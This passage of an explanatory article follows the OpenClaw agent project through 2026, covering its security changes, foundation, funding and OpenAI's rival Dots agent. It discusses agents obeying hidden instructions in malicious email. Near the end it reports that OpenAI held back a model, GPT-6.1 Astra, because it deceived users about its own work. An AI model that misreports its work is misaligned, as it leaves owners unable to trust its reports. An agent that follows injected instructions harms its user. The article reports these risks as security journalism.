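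He wrote that OpenClaw is for "one trusted person per agent", and people who share an agent share everything it can reach. This sensible rule addresses many complaints about agents in group chats. It doesn't help with the malicious email, because the agent's only user is trustworthy and the danger comes from what she asks it to read.

The OpenClaw team fixed faults in how the software checked identities and approved commands, even where ordinary users lost some features as a result. The project's roadmap describes 148 automatic rules, each based on an advisory, report or review, that search new code for mistakes the project has made before. OpenAI also gave the project Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, which offers some support to people who had expected the hire to make agents safer.

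Permission requests were a harder problem. An agent can ask its owner before every risky step, but the requests soon arrive faster than anyone can read them. According to the roadmap, people switch within minutes to "YOLO mode", in which the agent stops asking. The project was still researching requests that take the task into account, so that agents would ask rarely enough for owners to pay attention. The roadmap promised more defensible agents, but not "risk-free" ones.

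### Version 2.0 and after

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. In *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, Rudolph (2026) calls it by far the largest update in the project's history, with more than 16,000 sets of changes from 933 contributors. The developers simplified installation, rebuilt the browser app and let several people work with the same agent. They now welcomed beginners, whom Shadow had earlier warned not to use OpenClaw.

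The release did improve security. OpenClaw's security notes for *v2026.8.1* describe approvals that apply only to the exact command and person concerned. Users can choose how much freedom an agent has in each conversation, from read-only to full access. The agent can also use some passwords without the model seeing them, which helps defend against prompt injection because the model can't reveal them. But existing conversations kept their old permissions unless somebody changed them.

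The British technology news site The Register reported in *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) that OpenClaw 2.0 still left the sandbox off unless the user turned it on. Without a sandbox, the agent's tools run directly on the user's computer, according to *Sandboxing*, an OpenClaw documentation page from before the release. The Register also found that OpenClaw stored passwords and access keys on disk without encryption, so hiding them from the model would not protect them from someone who copied the files. It concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier to start using but not secure by default.

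The sandbox matters more than encryption. Encryption is of limited use when an agent runs all day and must unlock its own passwords. A sandbox limits the damage from a bad skill, a hidden instruction or a misunderstanding, though it can't fully prevent theft by email if the agent still has access to the inbox. An expert can weigh this up and switch the sandbox on, but a beginner will probably keep the installer's default settings.

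Sharing OpenClaw also posed a problem. The new version let owners give people different roles, but according to the security notes, these roles don't isolate users who might attack one another. The next release, in early September, loosened a default. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, agents with the relevant tools on a shared gateway can now read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users, unless somebody has set a stricter limit. The project advises owners to check this setting before upgrading, and tells people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways.

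## What became of the February promises?

By December 2026 Steinberger and OpenAI had kept most of the promises they made in February. OpenClaw had a foundation, its code was still free under the MIT licence, it still ran on rival companies' models, and Steinberger still led it. The promise that it would stay independent is harder to judge, because Steinberger makes the technical decisions while working for OpenAI, which has sold its own always-on agent since September.

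### From announcement to foundation

The foundation took nearly five months to launch. Dave Morin explained the plan on the podcast This Week in Startups on 3 March. Morin founded the investment firm Offline Ventures and became the foundation's first board member from outside the project. The notes for the episode, *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), list what an open-source project needs to last, including a legal entity, wealthy sponsors and maintainers. They also include the statement that Steinberger "retains directional control", so the early plan was for the foundation to support him rather than take over from him.

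Volunteers ran the project until the foundation hired staff. Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes how they struggled to keep up with its technical and logistical demands. They had to choose whether OpenClaw would remain an experimental hacker project or become a tool that companies could rely on.

The foundation launched publicly on 8 July with a post on OpenClaw's website signed "Dave & Peter". The post introduced its first full-time team, with six engineers and four people working on partnerships, finance, community and recruitment. The chief architect is Vincent Koc, a volunteer maintainer who, according to AI Engineer's *Vincent Koc*, had run data teams at the Australian companies Qantas and hipages before working at Comet, an AI company. In February, OpenAI had reportedly wanted to hire several of the maintainers. Because the foundation employs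 its own engineers, it depends less on OpenAI than it would have if they had all followed Steinberger there.

### What the non-profit status requires

The OpenClaw Foundation is a 501(c)(3), a nonprofit under the section of the US tax code that covers charities. Such organizations generally pay no federal income tax, and American donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, they must serve a charitable, educational, scientific or similar purpose, and can't operate for the private benefit of insiders or a single company. They can pay staff reasonable salaries but have no shareholders and can't distribute profits. If one closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable or public purpose.

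OpenAI therefore can't buy shares in the foundation, as it could in a start-up. But the tax rules leave most questions about control open. They allow a donor's employee to sit on the board or lead the technical work, and they don't determine which features the programmers build or whose models they test first. Non-profit status also doesn't guarantee that a project will stay as its founders described it. OpenAI itself began as a non-profit in 2015 and later built one of the world's most valuable companies.

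A 501(c)(3) must show its application for tax exemption and its annual returns to anyone who asks. The returns name the directors, give the pay of senior staff and state whether the organisation has a conflict-of-interest policy, which the law doesn't require. The public copy usually leaves out donors' names. The foundation's first full return will probably not appear until 2027.

### Who pays for it

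The launch post names four major donors to the foundation: Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company, the University of Michigan and OpenAI. Some coverage of the launch had described OpenAI as the only confirmed funder. Michigan, the largest donor, is a useful counterweight to OpenAI because it has no competing agent to sell. The university has also opened an Institute for Agentic Computing, which will use OpenClaw in scientific and engineering research.

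Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, became a sponsor in September, as Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. The company already had a team working on OpenClaw, including one of the core maintainers. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, pays full-time maintainers to work on security, stability and ClawHub, and Microsoft contributes code. This help may matter as much as money, since the people who write the code influence what it does.

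The launch post gives no donation amounts and doesn't specify whether "largest donor" refers only to cash. OpenAI gives the project both money and free use of its models. For a team that writes most of its code with AI, the free use could be worth more than a large cash donation.

One donor, Offline Holdings, may be connected to the board. It shares part of its name with Morin's firm, Offline Ventures, though the post doesn't mention a link. Board members often give to their own charities, and it wouldn't be improper, but outsiders can't tell how many donors are independent of the people in charge.

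### How independent is OpenClaw?

Steinberger answered this on X at the time of the launch by saying, "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw." He added that the foundation has sponsors rather than owners. This is correct as a description of the legal position.

The MIT licence protects users more than the foundation does. If Steinberger started running OpenClaw for OpenAI's benefit, anyone could copy the code and develop it separately. Microsoft and Nvidia could realistically do this, since they have built products on OpenClaw and have plenty of engineers. That gives Steinberger a reason to keep them happy, even if nobody ever copies the code.

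A fork would still be difficult, because the new project would have to find another name, build or copy a registry of skills, and persuade users to move. The launch post doesn't mention who owns the name "OpenClaw", and Steinberger and Altman didn't say in February either.

Steinberger has also kept his promise about other companies' models. The installer in version 2.0 checks for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, access keys and models already on the user's computer, according to *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This suggests that he is not trying to push users towards GPT. Nvidia's version, NemoClaw, installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's own open models.

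The foundation wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", where every lab can connect its models and help write common standards. It has set up councils on how agents identify themselves, how to test them and how businesses should install them. Morin and Steinberger wrote that it works with more than 30 organisations "across every major AI lab, cloud, and platform", but the partners they named don't include Anthropic, Google or Meta, three of OpenAI's main competitors. Those companies may be taking part quietly, but their public support would make the claim to neutrality more convincing.

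The main reason for doubt is a line in the launch post: "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." Suppose a volunteer writes a feature that lets people move their history and scheduled tasks from OpenAI's agent to OpenClaw in one click. Users would like it, but OpenAI might not. Steinberger could well accept it, but he would be deciding whether to help his employer's customers leave. In February he cited a similar conflict, over an audit log, as a reason not to start a company.

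Morin and Steinberger compare the foundation to those behind Linux, Apache and Mozilla. The Linux comparison works against them on this point, because Linus Torvalds, who makes the final decisions on the Linux kernel, works for the Linux Foundation and not for a company that sells Linux. Mozilla is a closer match, because for years it has received most of its income from Google, whose Chrome browser competes with Mozilla's Firefox. Mozilla has kept making a separate browser throughout, but it would be in serious trouble if Google stopped paying.

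The foundation has a charter and a technical steering committee, but the launch post doesn't include the charter, a full list of board members or any rules on conflicts of interest. It also leaves unclear whether the committee can overrule Steinberger. He and Morin wrote that OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw open and independent, which goes further than Altman's February post, but didn't publish the terms. If OpenAI broke that commitment, users would have no obvious way to enforce it.

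### Steinberger's work at OpenAI

In February Steinberger said that OpenAI had made strong commitments to let him work on OpenClaw. He now leads Claw Labs, an OpenAI team that works on what the launch post calls "shared product improvements". OpenClaw presumably gets free engineering work, and OpenAI can use the same improvements in its own products. The post doesn't include the team's size or how it divides its time between OpenClaw and OpenAI's products.

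He also got the computing power he wanted. In October, Steinberger claimed to have used $10 million worth of tokens in a month (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*). That is at least 500 times what OpenClaw cost him each month before the hire.

The comparison is rough because Steinberger paid the earlier costs himself, while the $10 million is probably what a customer would have paid, and OpenAI's cost of running the models is likely lower. It's also unclear how much of the work was for OpenClaw. If even a tenth of it was, OpenAI was giving the project the equivalent of $1 million that month through Steinberger alone, which a charity funded by ordinary donations could not easily replace.

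### Dots, OpenAI's own agent

Altman's main promise in February was that personal agents would quickly become central to OpenAI's products. On 29 September, at its annual developer conference, OpenAI introduced Dots. They are always-on agents for tasks such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel, managing budgets and writing software, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

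| | OpenClaw | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | The user's computer or a server she rents | A separate cloud computer for each agent |
| Language model | The user's choice | GPT-6 Astra at launch |
| How to reach it | WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other chat apps | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams or a phone call |
| Cost | Free software, plus any charges for the model | A paid ChatGPT plan |

*OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The first users were Pro and Business Premium customers in certain countries. Altman told reporters to expect a version for "billions of people someday".

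Early testers liked the idea of Dots more than its execution. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) compares Dots to OpenClaw and says it sorted his email and Slack messages. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he hadn't read. But it dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often couldn't connect to the browser. Shipper used it constantly but advised most people to wait a week or two. The technology journalist Casey Newton had a better experience, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). His agent turned down a radio interview that conflicted with his schedule, and filled in part of an insurance form after finding his lease and searching city websites.

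No known source says that Steinberger worked on Dots. He may have, since he leads an agents team at OpenAI and Altman hired him to work on this kind of product. Dots's resemblance to OpenClaw is weak evidence that he did, because by September Meta and several other companies were offering similar agents. Meta's, called Muse, was free and already popular.

OpenAI's Dots fit poorly with the foundation's stated purpose. In July, Morin and Steinberger complained that today's AI is "locked in someone else's cloud" and promised people an agent on their own machine. Less than three months later, OpenAI, one of the foundation's major donors, launched an agent that runs in the cloud. The two products can coexist, because some people want control and others want convenience. But every improvement to OpenClaw now also strengthens a competitor to a product OpenAI sells.

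Running agents in the cloud does have a safety advantage. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each agent, secure sign-ins, rules users can set and a separate check before the agent acts. An agent on a separate machine also has less opportunity to damage the files on its owner's laptop, whereas OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off by default.

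Separation doesn't remove the lethal trifecta, however, so an attack by malicious email could still succeed. The risk depends largely on whether the separate check stops an agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction. OpenAI's list of safeguards can't show how often the check does this.

The day before Dots launched, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) calls this a delay, but according to the account of Newton's test, OpenAI scrapped the model. Altman and his colleagues stressed that Dots used the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better behaved. Holding back the newer model was sensible, because an agent that misreports its work is particularly dangerous when its owner isn't watching.

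Dots are closer than OpenClaw was in February to being an agent Steinberger's mother could use, because she wouldn't have to install anything. But the first version was for paying customers, and Shipper reports that he and his agent both got confused about which computer or chat window the agent should be working in.

### OpenClaw after a year

OpenClaw turned one on 24 November 2026, counting from the day the name Warelay entered its README. The New Stack, a site for software developers, marked the anniversary by interviewing Koc. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), the interview covered the project's rapid growth, its attempts to win over large companies and its role as "Meta's muse". The pun suggests that OpenClaw influenced Meta's agent.

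The interest in large companies had been visible since version 2.0. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) describes a personal agent turning into something for teams. In February, sathish316 had predicted on Hacker News that OpenClaw would end up serving OpenAI's business customers. The prediction was half right. OpenClaw did turn towards businesses, but Microsoft, Red Hat and Nvidia also wanted that, and the features are in the free version.

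Development continued after the hire. Of the 933 people who contributed to version 2.0, 569 had never contributed before, and the release accounted for about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. But 凤凰网 reports that the team went almost seven weeks without a release because its old methods no longer worked with so many people and changes.

By then, Franzen found, Google search interest in OpenClaw had fallen substantially from its March peak. People may still have been using it, since someone who already has OpenClaw installed has little reason to search for it.

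The usage figures are hard to reconcile. In July Morin and Steinberger wrote that 4.5 million new "claws" were appearing every week, while OpenClaw's home page lists half a million systems running the software. Both could be true if one system can run many agents, or if people create most agents for a single task and then abandon them. Neither figure shows how many people still use OpenClaw a month after installing it.
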